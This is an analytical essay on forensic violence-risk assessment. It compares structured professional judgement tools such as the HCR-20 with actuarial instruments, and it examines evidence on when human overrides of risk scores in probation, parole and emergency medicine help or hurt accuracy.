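Chevalier tested this by pooling 69 samples, with 10,871 people, that had both total scores and summary ratings. The average AUC was 0.701 for the ratings and 0.698 for the totals, and the two differed significantly in only eight samples. Judgement evidently did not make the ranking worse. The comparison slightly favours the totals, because a three-level scale gives many people the same rating, which usually lowers the AUC somewhat.

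Chevalier also put both measures into the same statistical model to test whether the rating adds information among people with equal totals. It did, with an odds ratio of 1.96. If the steps from low to moderate and from moderate to high have the same effect, then of two people with equal totals, the one rated a step higher has about twice the odds of the outcome. If the first person's risk is 20%, the second's is about 33%. A rating can add this much without ranking people better overall, because the errors in the ratings and the totals affect different people. Researchers might publish such analyses only when the results are favourable, so Chevalier asked those who ran the original studies for further results.

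The average hides some disagreement over whether assessors' summary ratings predict violence better than summed item scores. In a 2009 review of tools for predicting sexual violence, which Chevalier cites, people who reoffended and those who did not differed by 0.67 standard deviations on actuarial scores, 0.66 on the summed items of an SPJ tool and only 0.46 on its summary ratings. For aggression inside hospitals, a 2013 review of the HCR-20 found a larger difference on the summary ratings (1.16) than on the item totals (0.65). Assessors may do better when the violence is close at hand and they know the ward, but two reviews are too few to show it.

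The 100 released patients mentioned above come from *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, one of the first direct tests of the summary rating. Two trained raters applied Version 2 of the HCR-20 to the patients' files as they stood at discharge. Other researchers, who did not know the ratings, recorded later violence. Over an average of 43 months, 22 patients were violent. The summary ratings had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.74, depending on the type of violence. Adding them to a model that already included the summed scores improved it about as much as adding the summed scores had. But the summed scores predicted less well here than in some earlier studies, so the summary ratings had more room to improve the model.

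Both raters read 50 of the files. They gave the same summary rating in 35 cases, and neither chose low where the other chose high. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement was at least 0.70 on eight of the ten historical factors, but between 0.01 and 0.54 on the five factors about the patient's future. The invented man's high rating depends heavily on factors of this kind, so a second assessor working from the same file might well have called him moderate.

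Comparisons between SPJ tools and separate actuarial instruments have also found little difference. In *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, Guy (2008) collected 113 reports on SPJ tools and found that neither type was clearly better in the 44 samples that allowed a direct comparison. Guy concluded that SPJ tools did best when researchers used the summary rating. Chevalier objects that Guy averaged the rating and the total within each sample to get a single AUC, which obscures any difference between them.

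A later study followed 100 men for ten years after they completed a community treatment programme for sexual offending. Research assistants had rated them with the Risk for Sexual Violence Protocol (RSVP), an SPJ tool, and scored them on two actuarial instruments. All three were similarly accurate, though with only 100 men the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. Palo Alto University's *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms* claims more in its headline than this study found.

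The newest review of forensic patients gives less reason for confidence in either method. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covers 50 studies of 36 tools, with 10,460 patients discharged from secure hospitals. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUC was 0.69 for both Version 2 of the HCR-20 and the VRAG. The team judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, partly because of poor statistical methods, and only one study reported calibration.

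There were too few suitable studies of Version 3 to pool. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women* tested it on only 54 women from Australian prisons, and its total score was barely better than guessing at ranking them for violent reoffending (0.57 on a measure similar to the AUC). Staff had often assessed the women long before their release, which may partly explain the weak result.

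### Who tests the tools

Many of the people who study these instruments also developed them. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) used data from 83 studies of nine common tools to compare studies by a tool's designers with independent ones. It compared them on the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. If a tool flags 20% of the people who will not offend, a ratio of 6.22 means it flags 61% of those who will, and a ratio of 3.08 means it flags 44%.

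Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Two earlier reviews found no such gap, but developers of the VRAG wrote one, and two developers of the HCR-20 supervised the other, Guy's. Singh and colleagues also looked for conflict-of-interest statements in 25 studies by designers or translators of a tool and found none that mentioned the connection.

These interests affect both sides of the SPJ debate. Half of the designers' samples were used to test actuarial tools. Douglas, Ogloff and Hart wrote the study of 100 patients, and Douglas and Hart also co-wrote the HCR-20. Hart helped to write both the RSVP and the study that tested it. Simon Fraser University, where the HCR-20's developers are based, cites meta-analyses in which the tool does "as well or better than other approaches". The evidence above supports "as well" but not a general claim of "better".

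Critics can have a stake too. Most of the team behind the 2023 review works at the University of Oxford, and FoVOx, a competing tool for forensic patients, has Oxford in its name. Disclosure has improved in some places. In the 2021 review, Viljoen states that she is an author of a risk tool for adolescents, though none of the reviewed studies had tested it. But *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* describes a recent case in which the lead developer of the TRAP-18, a commercial tool, is an author of most of its validation studies and may receive royalties.

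### What "high" means without a number

A rating with no probability attached can't be well or badly calibrated. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* warns against interpreting low, medium and high categories as probabilities of reoffending. But a tribunal told that someone is "high" risk will still act on some idea of how likely violence is. The nearest equivalent to checking calibration is to check whether people rated high in one place are about as violent as people rated high in another.

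Rates of violence among people classed as high risk vary widely between samples. Researchers collected these rates for eight common tools, in 57 samples with 13,045 participants. The median was 12.9% a year, but half the samples had rates below 6.5% or above 19%. The table shows four of the tools, including the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY), a structured professional judgement tool for adolescents.

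| Tool | Type | Samples | Lowest yearly rate | Highest yearly rate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCR-20 | SPJ | 9 | 5.0% | 100% | 40.6% |
| SAVRY | SPJ | 9 | 4.3% | 100% | 38.6% |
| VRAG | Actuarial | 10 | 6.5% | 75.0% | 22.4% |
| Static-99 | Actuarial | 9 | 3.4% | 13.6% | 7.1% |

The extreme figures result partly from how the researchers calculated yearly rates. They divided each group's rate by the length of its follow-up, which was less than a month in the shortest case, and capped the result at 100% a year. If 10% of a group is violent within one month, the yearly rate comes out at 120%, which the cap reduces to 100%. The range of 5% to 100% for the HCR-20 therefore exaggerates how much the meaning of "high" varies. The threefold difference between 6.5% and 19% is better evidence because it leaves out the extremes.

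Much of the variation follows the base rate. For each additional percentage point of violence among the people *not* rated high-risk, the odds of violence in the high-risk group rose by 7%, so a ten-point increase would roughly double them. This estimate combines actuarial and SPJ tools. Rates of violence were no more stable in groups rated high-risk by actuarial tools than in those rated high-risk by SPJ tools. The researchers concluded that clinicians need local base rates, but noted that no resource listed them for different types of violence and patient.

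The high-risk groups were also more violent when assessors had used an SPJ tool. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, the odds of violence were 25% lower in the actuarial groups. The researchers doubted that this showed an advantage for judgement, because the two methods discriminate about equally well. They thought it more likely that their own cutoffs for a "high" actuarial score were too low to match what clinicians mean by it. A lower cutoff puts more medium-risk people in the high-risk group, which lowers the group's average risk. They suggested reserving the label for higher scores in future comparisons.

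*Standardized risk levels for violent recidivism risk assessed with the HCR-20* (2024) tries to give HCR-20 results a fixed meaning by fitting them to a five-level scale meant to work for any instrument. It uses data on 411 men for Version 2 and 66 for Version 3. The Version 2 data supported only four distinct levels. The method uses the numerical codes, so it gives the total a meaning but leaves the summary rating as vague as before. A hospital could help its own reviewers more by recording every summary rating and counting how many people at each level were later violent.

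### Prevention and prediction

Defenders of SPJ object that these comparisons use the wrong standard, because the assessment is meant to prevent violence, and when it succeeds, the prediction of violence turns out wrong. If the hospital gives the invented man injections and supported housing, and he never hurts anyone again, he counts as a false positive in a study of accuracy.

The effect could be large. Suppose assessors rate 100 patients as high risk and 300 as low risk. Without special care, 40 of the first group and 30 of the second would become violent, and the AUC would be 0.69. Staff concentrate on the high-risk group and prevent 25 of the 40 expected violent cases. Now 15% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group are violent, and the AUC is 0.55. Judged by the AUC, the ratings look almost useless, although they helped staff cut violence by more than a third.

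A supporter of actuarial scores can reply that rates of 15% and 10% are also what one would expect if the assessors could barely tell patients apart and the extra care did nothing. The defence applies equally to high VRAG scores, since hospitals act on those too. It is weaker where researchers made the ratings afterwards from old files, as in the study of 100 patients, because those ratings could not have changed anyone's care. Staff may still have noticed the same warning signs and responded to them, so the defence keeps some force even there.

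Structured professional judgement (SPJ) and actuarial scores serve partly different purposes. Palo Alto University advises choosing the instrument according to what the court or hospital has asked for. If it wants only the likelihood of reoffending, an actuarial score is enough, and adding the RSVP, an SPJ tool, may be redundant. If it also wants a plan for treatment and supervision, an SPJ tool covers both. But a tribunal can't determine from a summary rating or a percentile rank whether someone is more likely than not to reoffend.

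The claim that SPJ prevents violence needs its own evidence, from studies that compare violence with and without the tool. Of the 206 HCR-20 studies that Challinor and colleagues reviewed, only one made that comparison. In 2004 Belfrage and colleagues trained the staff of a wing in a maximum-security prison, assessed its residents with the HCR-20 and had teams draw up management plans. Violent incidents fell from 14 a year to 5. But the study covered only 47 residents and compared the wing only with its own past, so the fall could have come from the training, a change of residents or an unusually violent year beforehand.

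Randomised trials can rule out such explanations. Challinor and colleagues cite two exceptions, a randomised trial in 2008 and a 2011 study that extended it. Both used the Brøset Violence Checklist, a six-item actuarial tool.

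## The argument for letting a human override a score

Most actuarial tools in corrections let staff override the score. *Betting Against the Odds* describes how Andrews and colleagues added an override to the LSI-R in 1990 as a compromise between a strict formula and unstructured judgement. In its *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance v3.3*, the prison and probation service for England and Wales (HMPPS) asks its staff to use the official reoffending scores alongside their professional judgement.

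"Alongside" gives no help when the two conflict. Grove and Meehl imagine an equation that predicts success for an applicant to dental school and a dean's committee that predicts failure from the same facts. The school can't both admit and reject him, so one prediction has to win. An override rule lets the human's prediction win. If the aim is more accurate decisions, the case for such a rule has four premises:

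1. The reviewer has relevant information that the score lacks.
2. The reviewer can tell in which cases it matters.
3. The reviewer weighs it against the right starting probability.
4. The reviewer is free to act on the result, and does.

### Information outside the score

The first premise is the easiest to believe, because a formula uses only a few of the many facts about a person's life. Gottfredson and Moriarty (2006), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, point to demeanour and rare life events. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* gives the example of a woman with a high score who is physically incapacitated. The federal probation officer who hears about threats that never led to an arrest also has information the score lacks, because the PCRA counts arrests.

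The argument for letting a human override a score assumes that the reviewer has facts the formula lacks and that those facts help predict the outcome. This premise is false if the reviewer reads only the file that supplied the formula's facts, or if the extra facts don't predict the outcome. For example, a man may be sullen in an interview because he slept badly, and his mood may have no bearing on his risk.

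It also fails, less obviously, through double counting, when the reason for an override is already an item in the score. Suppose a man's score gives him a 6% chance of reoffending, and the officer notices his drug problem, his old arrests and his friends who offend, each of which is twice as common among reoffenders as among other people. If she treats them as three new pieces of evidence, she doubles his odds three times, from 6 to 94 up to 48 to 94, which is a probability of 34%. But the PCRA has items for all three, so the 6% already includes them. Everyone with the same answers on those items has the drug problem, so it can't help distinguish the reoffenders in that group from the rest. Its likelihood ratio in that group is 1, and his risk is still 6%.

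Facts closely related to an item cause a milder version of the same error. For instance, a debt to a dealer probably adds little once the score includes a drug problem. The relevant likelihood ratio is therefore the one among people with the same score, which can be much smaller than the one in the whole population. *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, from MHS, a company that publishes such tools, calls the error "double dipping" and recommends training to prevent it. When an assessor is worried about a need such as addiction, the company advises treating the problem instead of raising the score.

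An officer might reply that the formula gives drug problems too little weight. She may be right, but then the score is wrong for everyone with a drug problem, and the remedy is to change the weight.

### Testing for extra information

An institution can test the first premise with its own records. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) did so in *Auditing for Human Expertise* for 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score, uses nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. The team counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

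Researchers paired patients who were identical on nine facts and asked what would happen if the two patients in each pair swapped decisions. If doctors used nothing useful beyond those facts, swaps should remove errors as often as they add them. In most of the 1,000 pairs, a swap would have made no difference because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In the other 44, doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one had a bad outcome. Doctors had correctly admitted the patient who had the bad outcome in 42 of those 44 pairs.

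The doctors evidently had useful information that the score lacks. They may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. One weakness of the test is that admission can affect the recorded outcome, since a patient at home can't receive urgent hospital treatment. The team argues that this matters less here because a different specialist chooses the treatment and the records show who came back, but these points only reduce the problem.

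Even with their extra information, the doctors were less accurate than a simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1. Their decisions were right for 55% of patients and caught 99% of the bad outcomes. The rule would have been right for 60% and caught 98%.

Pairing works with nine simple facts, but hardly any two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for cases that are indistinguishable to a whole class of models. Let X be the recorded data, Y the outcome and α a small number. A set S of cases is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

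|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

To test whether an expert adds anything to the models, an analyst divides all the cases into sets within which no model's predictions track the outcome by more than a trivial amount. The analyst then calculates the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes in each set, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. If the covariance is clearly different from zero, the expert is contributing something that the models lack.

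Within each set, the analyst can fit a simple equation that predicts the outcome from the expert's prediction. The paper proves that this equation's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's prediction and the outcome, minus 2α.

The team tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But in one set of 148 X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms flagged every image, while the radiologists' readings still helped distinguish patients who had a collapsed lung from those who did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients in that set who did not have one.

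These radiologists saw only the images, so they had no private information. They read the images in a way that the eight algorithms did not, and a better algorithm might do as well. The comparison may also favour the radiologists, because the "true" diagnosis was the majority vote of five others with the same training.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave the classic defence of the second premise in 1954. In Grove and Meehl's version, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but nobody would stick with that figure after learning that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Each kind of exception may be too rare for a formula to include, but there are many kinds, and together they could affect a sizeable share of people.

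Grove and Meehl reply with simple arithmetic. When a clinician and a formula agree, they are right equally often. If clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would beat it overall. Studies show that they rarely do, so they can't usually be right when they disagree. Dawes, Faust and Meehl made a similar point in *Science* in 1989, arguing that people who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, or "broken legs". Grove and Meehl blame selective memory, because a clinician remembers the mistakes she could have prevented by overriding the formula and overlooks the ones she would have caused.

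The broken leg is an unusually easy case because anyone can check that the professor is in a cast, and everyone knows what a cast does to a person's movements. The officer who hears about threats, by contrast, must decide whether the former partner's account is accurate and then estimate how often men who make such threats go on to be violent. The case of the physically incapacitated woman is closer to the broken leg, though even she could commit some kinds of offence.

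Grove and Meehl themselves point out that the arithmetic leaves a gap, because many disagreements with a formula involve no special fact. The clinician has only weighed the same facts differently, and perhaps inconsistently from case to case. Suppose she disagrees with the formula about 100 people. For 10 of them she knows a special fact, such as a broken leg, and she is right about 9. For the other 90 she has only reweighted the file, and she is right about 36. Overall she is right about 45 people and the formula about 55, so she looks like a poor judge. But if she overrode the formula only for the 10, the decisions would be right for 63 people.

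Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians might occasionally improve on a formula if they set a high threshold for departing from it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) has since found 21 studies of real overrides. Prison services have adopted the idea in looser form. Correctional Service of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* (2015) accepts that staff must sometimes depart from the score, but only "where appropriate", which restates the second premise without showing that staff can meet it.

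The X-ray example shows how an expert can satisfy the first premise and still gain almost nothing by overriding. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients in the flagged set had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. If the hospital had let the first radiologist overrule the algorithms on these patients, it would have avoided 18 false alarms and missed 17 collapsed lungs.

An institution can also use data to choose which cases get human judgement, so the reviewer doesn't have to recognise them. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the bleeding patients and sorted them into seven groups within which simple decision trees could not tell them apart. Doctors' decisions still carried information within the groups. Adding those decisions to the prediction for every patient lowered the squared error only from 0.144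 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

The team then considered a rule that left the decision to doctors for the one group of patients where their judgement seemed to add most, and automated the other 86% of decisions. Among patients who would have no bad outcome, the share admitted fell from 77% to 54%. But the share of bad outcomes caught also fell, from 99.7% to 97.4%, which is below the 99% minimum in medical guidelines. A hospital that follows the guidelines couldn't use this rule, though it might be acceptable where errors are less dangerous.

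### How strong the evidence must be

Suppose the reviewer does have a new fact and has rightly noticed that it matters. Whether it justifies an override depends on where she starts. Let p be the probability from the score, c the probability at the cutoff and L the likelihood ratio of the new fact among people with that score. Bayes' rule gives the new odds as L × p / (1 − p). An upward override makes sense only if these exceed the odds at the cutoff, c / (1 − c). Dividing both sides by the odds from the score gives the condition:

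L > [c / (1 − c)] / [p / (1 − p)]

The man's 6% risk is equivalent to odds of 0.064, and the 20% cutoff to odds of 0.25. L must be more than 3.9 to move him above the cutoff, so the officer's new fact must be about four times as common among men with his score who reoffend as among those who don't.

Now suppose she wrongly starts from 15%, which is odds of 0.176. She then thinks she needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 to reach the cutoff. If the threats she heard about have a likelihood ratio of 2, she will put his risk at 26% and raise his level. His actual risk is 11%, well below the cutoff.

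For a downward override, L must be *less* than the odds at the cutoff divided by the odds from the score. A man with a 50% risk has odds of 1, so L must be below 0.25, which means the fact must be more than four times as common among men who don't reoffend as among men who do. A reviewer who wrongly starts from 25% will require it to be only 1.3 times as common. The table gives the requirement for other starting points, with the cutoff still at 20%.

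| Probability from the score | Override | How many times as common the new fact must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Upward | 25 times, among people with the outcome |
| 6% | Upward | 3.9 times, among people with the outcome |
| 15% | Upward | 1.4 times, among people with the outcome |
| 25% | Downward | 1.3 times, among people without it |
| 50% | Downward | 4 times, among people without it |
| 80% | Downward | 16 times, among people without it |

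Near the cutoff, weak evidence is enough to justify an override, but little accuracy is at stake because the person was almost on the other side already. Far from the cutoff, an override needs evidence as strong as a broken leg. So few people at the cinema wear a hip cast that it hardly matters whether the reviewer starts from an 84% or a 50% chance that someone will go. With ordinary evidence, the starting estimate can decide the case, so a reviewer who generally overestimates risk will make too many upward overrides and too few downward ones.

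Reviewers can make an honest mistake about which probability to start from. If 15% of an officer's whole caseload reoffends, she may start from that figure and ignore the information the score gives about the man she is assessing. She may also trust a probability measured in a different population. A printed figure of 15% from a sample with a base rate of 31% corrects to 6% where the base rate is 14%, provided the correction's assumptions hold. Many reviewers see only a label such as "low" and have to estimate the probability themselves.

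*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* cites Meehl and Rosen's 1955 observation that their colleagues confused a sign's sensitivity with its positive predictive value. An officer makes the same mistake if she remembers that most of her violent reoffenders had made threats and infers that most men who make threats will reoffend. To find the likelihood ratio, she also needs to know how many of the men who did not violently reoffend had made threats, and she has little reason to remember those men.

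Some critics reject the idea of a starting probability for an individual. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, he is certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and his own life determines which. The statistician Bradford Hill gave an answer in 1952, arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is as useless as the statistician's table. Hill's answer seems right insofar as a reviewer who calls threats a bad sign is also generalising from other people.

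A more practical objection is that the reviewer's institution may not have the right starting probability. A reviewer in Alberta who correctly applied the formula above to the VRAG-R's printed 80% would still have started far too high, since only 18.5% of that group reoffended.

An institution can use a formula instead of asking reviewers to do this weighing. Gottfredson and Moriarty think scores and structured judgements work best together when a predetermined, tested formula combines them. The reviewer records what she has learned, and past outcomes determine how much it counts. Setting that weight requires enough past cases with the same kind of information, so this method can't handle rare exceptions.

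### Freedom to act

The fourth premise is false if the reviewer has no time to look beyond the score, accepts it without checking (automation bias), or reaches a different conclusion but keeps quiet. Federal officers need paperwork and a supervisor's approval to override a score. These requirements should discourage careless overrides, but they also make it easier to leave a wrong score alone.

Fear of blame can deter a reviewer from lowering a risk level even when her evidence meets the condition for a downward override. An officer who lowers a man's risk level can be blamed if he then attacks someone, because her signature is on the file. If she raises it needlessly, he spends months under closer supervision and nobody finds out that he was harmless.

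A habit of deferring can also weaken the argument's other premises over time. Recht warns that people who follow mechanical rules all day lose expertise and become complacent. A reviewer who has approved a thousand scores in a row may fail to notice a broken-leg case in the next file.

But greater freedom improves accuracy only if the first three premises hold. If officers routinely start from 15% instead of 6%, a timid officer will make better decisions than a confident one, and a supervisor who rejects most upward overrides may be doing a good job.

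Designers of a score can partly account for how people will use it. Alur and colleagues imagine one doctor who ignores a score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients aged 65 and older. The best score for the patients the first doctor leaves to the algorithm may not be the best for the second doctor's. Alur and colleagues prove that one set of predictions can be nearly the best for both, as long as the doctors decide when to ignore the score using fairly simple rules based on recorded facts. The proof does not cover a doctor who departs from the score because of something she saw at the bedside.

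### Reasons other than accuracy

An override can be right even if it doesn't improve predictive accuracy. Alur and colleagues note that there are often normative reasons to prefer a human decision-maker, and they caution against reading their test as a recommendation to automate.

Mercy is one reason an officer might override a score while accepting its estimate of the risk. For example, the officer might relax a man's supervision so that he can care for his dying mother. Recht observes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that actuarial evaluations leave out, and that the people affected care more about what happens to them than about the average outcome.

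The law may also require an override. If a statute forbids an agency from stopping a family's payments during an appeal, the caseworker must keep paying, however likely the claim is to be wrong. She is applying a rule, so she doesn't need to forecast anything.

If a man's risk score counts an arrest that belongs to someone else with the same name, someone should correct the record and run the formula again. The correction usually makes the prediction more accurate, but his claim to it doesn't depend on that. He could reasonably demand it even if such errors were too rare to change the score's AUC, or if his corrected score fell on the same side of the cutoff.

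Another argument rests on the right to be heard, which is the right to put your case to someone who can change the decision. Many people would value this even if the reviewer upheld the score every time, provided she really listened and could have decided otherwise. For this argument, the fourth premise matters even when the first three are false.

Mercy and the right to be heard mostly support downward overrides. An officer who raises a man's risk level because he seems dangerous is making a prediction, which is justified only if the premises about information and weighing hold. An institution therefore needs to record the reason for each override. Otherwise, researchers will count overrides made out of mercy as failed forecasts, and an officer who predicted wrongly can later claim she was being merciful.

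## What override records show in corrections, courts and child protection

Some agencies keep both the score's original risk level and the level after an override, so researchers can check which predicted better. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* covers 21 studies of eight risk tools for adults and young people. In the studies that separately analysed people whose levels were overridden, the pooled AUC was 0.674 for the original levels (95% interval 0.638 to 0.711) and 0.593 for the adjusted ones (0.540 to 0.646).

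Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the overrides removed nearly half of the tools' advantage over chance. The tools' original AUC of 0.674 for the people whose scores were overridden is about what they achieve with everyone. If assessors had picked out the people the tools misjudged, that AUC should have been low.

The drop to 0.593 is harder to interpret, because an AUC that covers only overridden people depends on how they rank against each other. Suppose assessors moved 100 people up one level and were right every time. The order within the group would stay the same, so the AUC wouldn't change even though every override was correct. The drop therefore suggests that assessors often made their biggest changes to the wrong people. It can't show whether overridden people as a group were riskier than their scores implied, because that requires comparing them with people whose levels nobody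 changed.

### Overrides in US federal probation

Cohen and colleagues analysed the largest set of records. Federal officers overrode the PCRA for 27,480 of 259,571 people, or 10.6%. Under federal policy, overrides should be rare, and developers of such tools suggest a ceiling of 10%, or even 2% to 3%. Nearly all the overrides raised a person's risk level, and only about 250 lowered it. Officers lowered the level of 33 of the roughly 22,000 people the PCRA rated as high risk.

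The table gives the AUC for any new arrest within 24 months, before and after each type of override.

| Type of override | People | AUC, original level | AUC, adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Much of the loss came from a blanket policy. The rules let officers move people convicted of sex offences to the top level whatever their score, and 93% of those who received this override ended up there. When nearly everyone has the same level, the levels barely rank people, so the AUC will be close to 0.5 however much the officers know.

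The policy also lowered the figure for all overrides. It accounted for about two-thirds of the people whom overrides moved into the high-risk category. Within 24 months, police had arrested 13.8% of the people it moved there, compared with 21.7% of those moved by discretionary overrides. The drop for discretionary overrides alone, from 0.67 to 0.63, is a fairer measure of officers' own judgement. It is much smaller than the drop for all overrides, but with 13,228 people it is too large to be due to chance.

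The policy had two defences. The first was that a general tool like the PCRA might not work for people convicted of sex offences. Later research found that it does predict their general and violent reoffending, and that police arrest many of them less often than other people under supervision. The second defence was caution. These figures do not fully rebut it, because they count all arrests, while the policy was meant to prevent a rare and very serious kind of offence.

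In Canada, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a successor to the LSI-R, among 1,905 people convicted of sex offences. Only 3.7% reoffended sexually, yet the tool predicted this with an AUC of 0.74. Assessors overrode it for 35% of these people, compared with 15% of people convicted of other crimes, and the overrides again made predictions worse, this time for every kind of reoffending. US federal policy now requires officers to finish a thorough background investigation before they assign a supervision level.

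### The reasons officers gave

Cohen and colleagues coded the written reasons for 11,502 of the discretionary overrides, many of which had more than one reason. The last column shows whether the PCRA or the policy overrides already covered each reason.

| Reason | Share of discretionary overrides | Already covered by |
|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 25.1% | PCRA score |
| Mental health | 14.2% | Policy override |
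| Noncompliance | 12.4% | PCRA score |
| Violent history or propensity | 12.4% | Policy override |
| History of sex offending | 9.8% | Policy override |
| Criminal history | 9.6% | PCRA score |
| New to supervision | 9.5% | Neither |
| Location monitoring | 8.9% | Neither |

More than half of the reasons concerned things the PCRA already scores, which also include employment problems and friends who offend, so these overrides risk counting the same fact twice. Cohen and colleagues suspect that officers think the tool underweights such problems, since many wrote at length about severe addictions and failures to seek treatment. Some of that detail may be new, because one person can have much more serious drug problems than another with the same rating.

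Some officers raised the risk level of people on location monitoring because supervising someone with an electronic tag takes more time. Like overrides made out of mercy, these are not failed predictions. *Betting Against the Odds* found something similar among 15,744 people in Quebec, where overrides were rare and clustered in a few combinations of circumstances. Frechette and Lussier, who did the study, think staff override when the predicted risk doesn't match the amount of management they believe a person needs. An agency could avoid confusing the two by recording risk and workload separately.

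### Whether closer supervision explains the result

A higher risk level also brings closer supervision. As with SPJ ratings, successful prevention can make a correct upward override look like a mistake.

Cohen and colleagues reply that the arrest rate among overridden people is 15.0% whether they are sorted by original or adjusted level, so the overrides only reshuffled the same cases. But the two rates have to be equal because they cover the same people and the same arrests, so comparing them can't show whether supervision prevented any arrests. Suppose police would have arrested 30 of 100 people under light supervision, and closer supervision cut that to 15. The rate would be 15% under either sorting, and if closer supervision had made no difference, it would be 30% under either sorting.

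They also made a more useful comparison, pairing people whose risk levels officers had overridden with people whose levels officers had left alone. They matched the pairs on sex, race, age, judicial district and scores in each part of the PCRA, and found matches for 94% of the people with discretionary overrides. The table shows the share of each group arrested again within 24 months. The figures for the matched people are approximate because they come from the published odds ratios.

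| Risk level | Matched people, level unchanged | Overridden people, by original level | Overridden people, by adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.5% | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 17% | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 27% | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| High | 37% | 18.8% (32 people) | 21.7% |

The second and last columns compare people with the same final level. If the people whom officers moved up to moderate had belonged there, their arrest rate should have been about 27%, but it was 18.1%. This comparison answers the supervision objection better than the reshuffling argument does, because both groups should have had roughly the same supervision.

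The second and third columns compare people with similar scores but different supervision. The arrest rate was one to four percentage points higher for people whose scores officers had overridden. Officers had apparently noticed something the score missed, although closer supervision may also have brought more offences to light. But each step up the scale corresponds to about ten percentage points of extra risk, so officers seem to have treated weak evidence as if it were strong.

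The sex-offence overrides show no sign of adding information about risk beyond the score. At the two lower levels combined, the arrest rate was about 11% for both the overridden people and their matched partners. At the moderate level, it was 25% for the overridden people and about 31% for their partners. The researchers did not match on type of offence because doing so would have excluded too many people. As a result, many of the partners had committed quite different crimes.

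Matching also can't account for what only the officer knew. She may have kept a closer watch on the people she was worried about than on others at the same level, or they may have responded better to supervision. An experiment that randomly varied supervision among people with the same score would settle the question.

The few downward overrides look better than the upward ones. Officers moved 175 people down to low risk, and police arrested 9.7% of them, compared with 17% of matched people who stayed at low/moderate, even though the first group presumably had lighter supervision. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 17 arrests, but officers may be fairly good at recognising people who are safer than their scores indicate.

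### A test in Georgia

In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) tried to measure directly how overrides affect rearrest. Georgia scores people on parole from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 or 10. The study covers 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 who scored 5, 6, 8 or 9, the scores next to a cutoff. Officers raised the supervision level for 1,254 of them and lowered it for 941.

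Police arrested 55% of people within three years when officers had raised their risk level, compared with 62% when officers had followed the score. The gap was 5 to 8 percentage points after different adjustments for background. Lowering the risk level made no significant difference.

If closer supervision caused that gap, some upward overrides that look like mistakes in other studies may have been successes. Assamidanov and Powell rely partly on Georgia's random assignment of officers to parolees. But they compare people who received an override with people who did not, and the officers chose who received one. Random assignment would help if the study compared parolees assigned to officers who override often with parolees assigned to other officers.

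The people whose risk level officers raised had more convictions for violence than the rest (0.49 on average, compared with 0.29) but fewer drug arrests (1.26 compared with 1.89), and they were a little older. Officers may have reacted to how serious the past offences were, while the outcome measured was any new arrest, including one for a minor offence. Adding criminal history to the model shrank the gap from 8 points to 6, which suggests that part of the gap reflects whom the officers picked.

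Assamidanov and Powell argue that selection works the other way. Officers raise the level of people they think are riskier, so the true benefit of supervision should be larger than it looks. Their argument assumes that officers can tell who is riskier, which is the point in dispute.

Even if the largest estimate is right, closer supervision prevents about one arrest in eight (a cut of 8 points from 62%). Without the extra supervision, the 7.4% arrest rate among the federal low-risk group with discretionary overrides would then have been about 8.5%, still only half the rate at the next level up.

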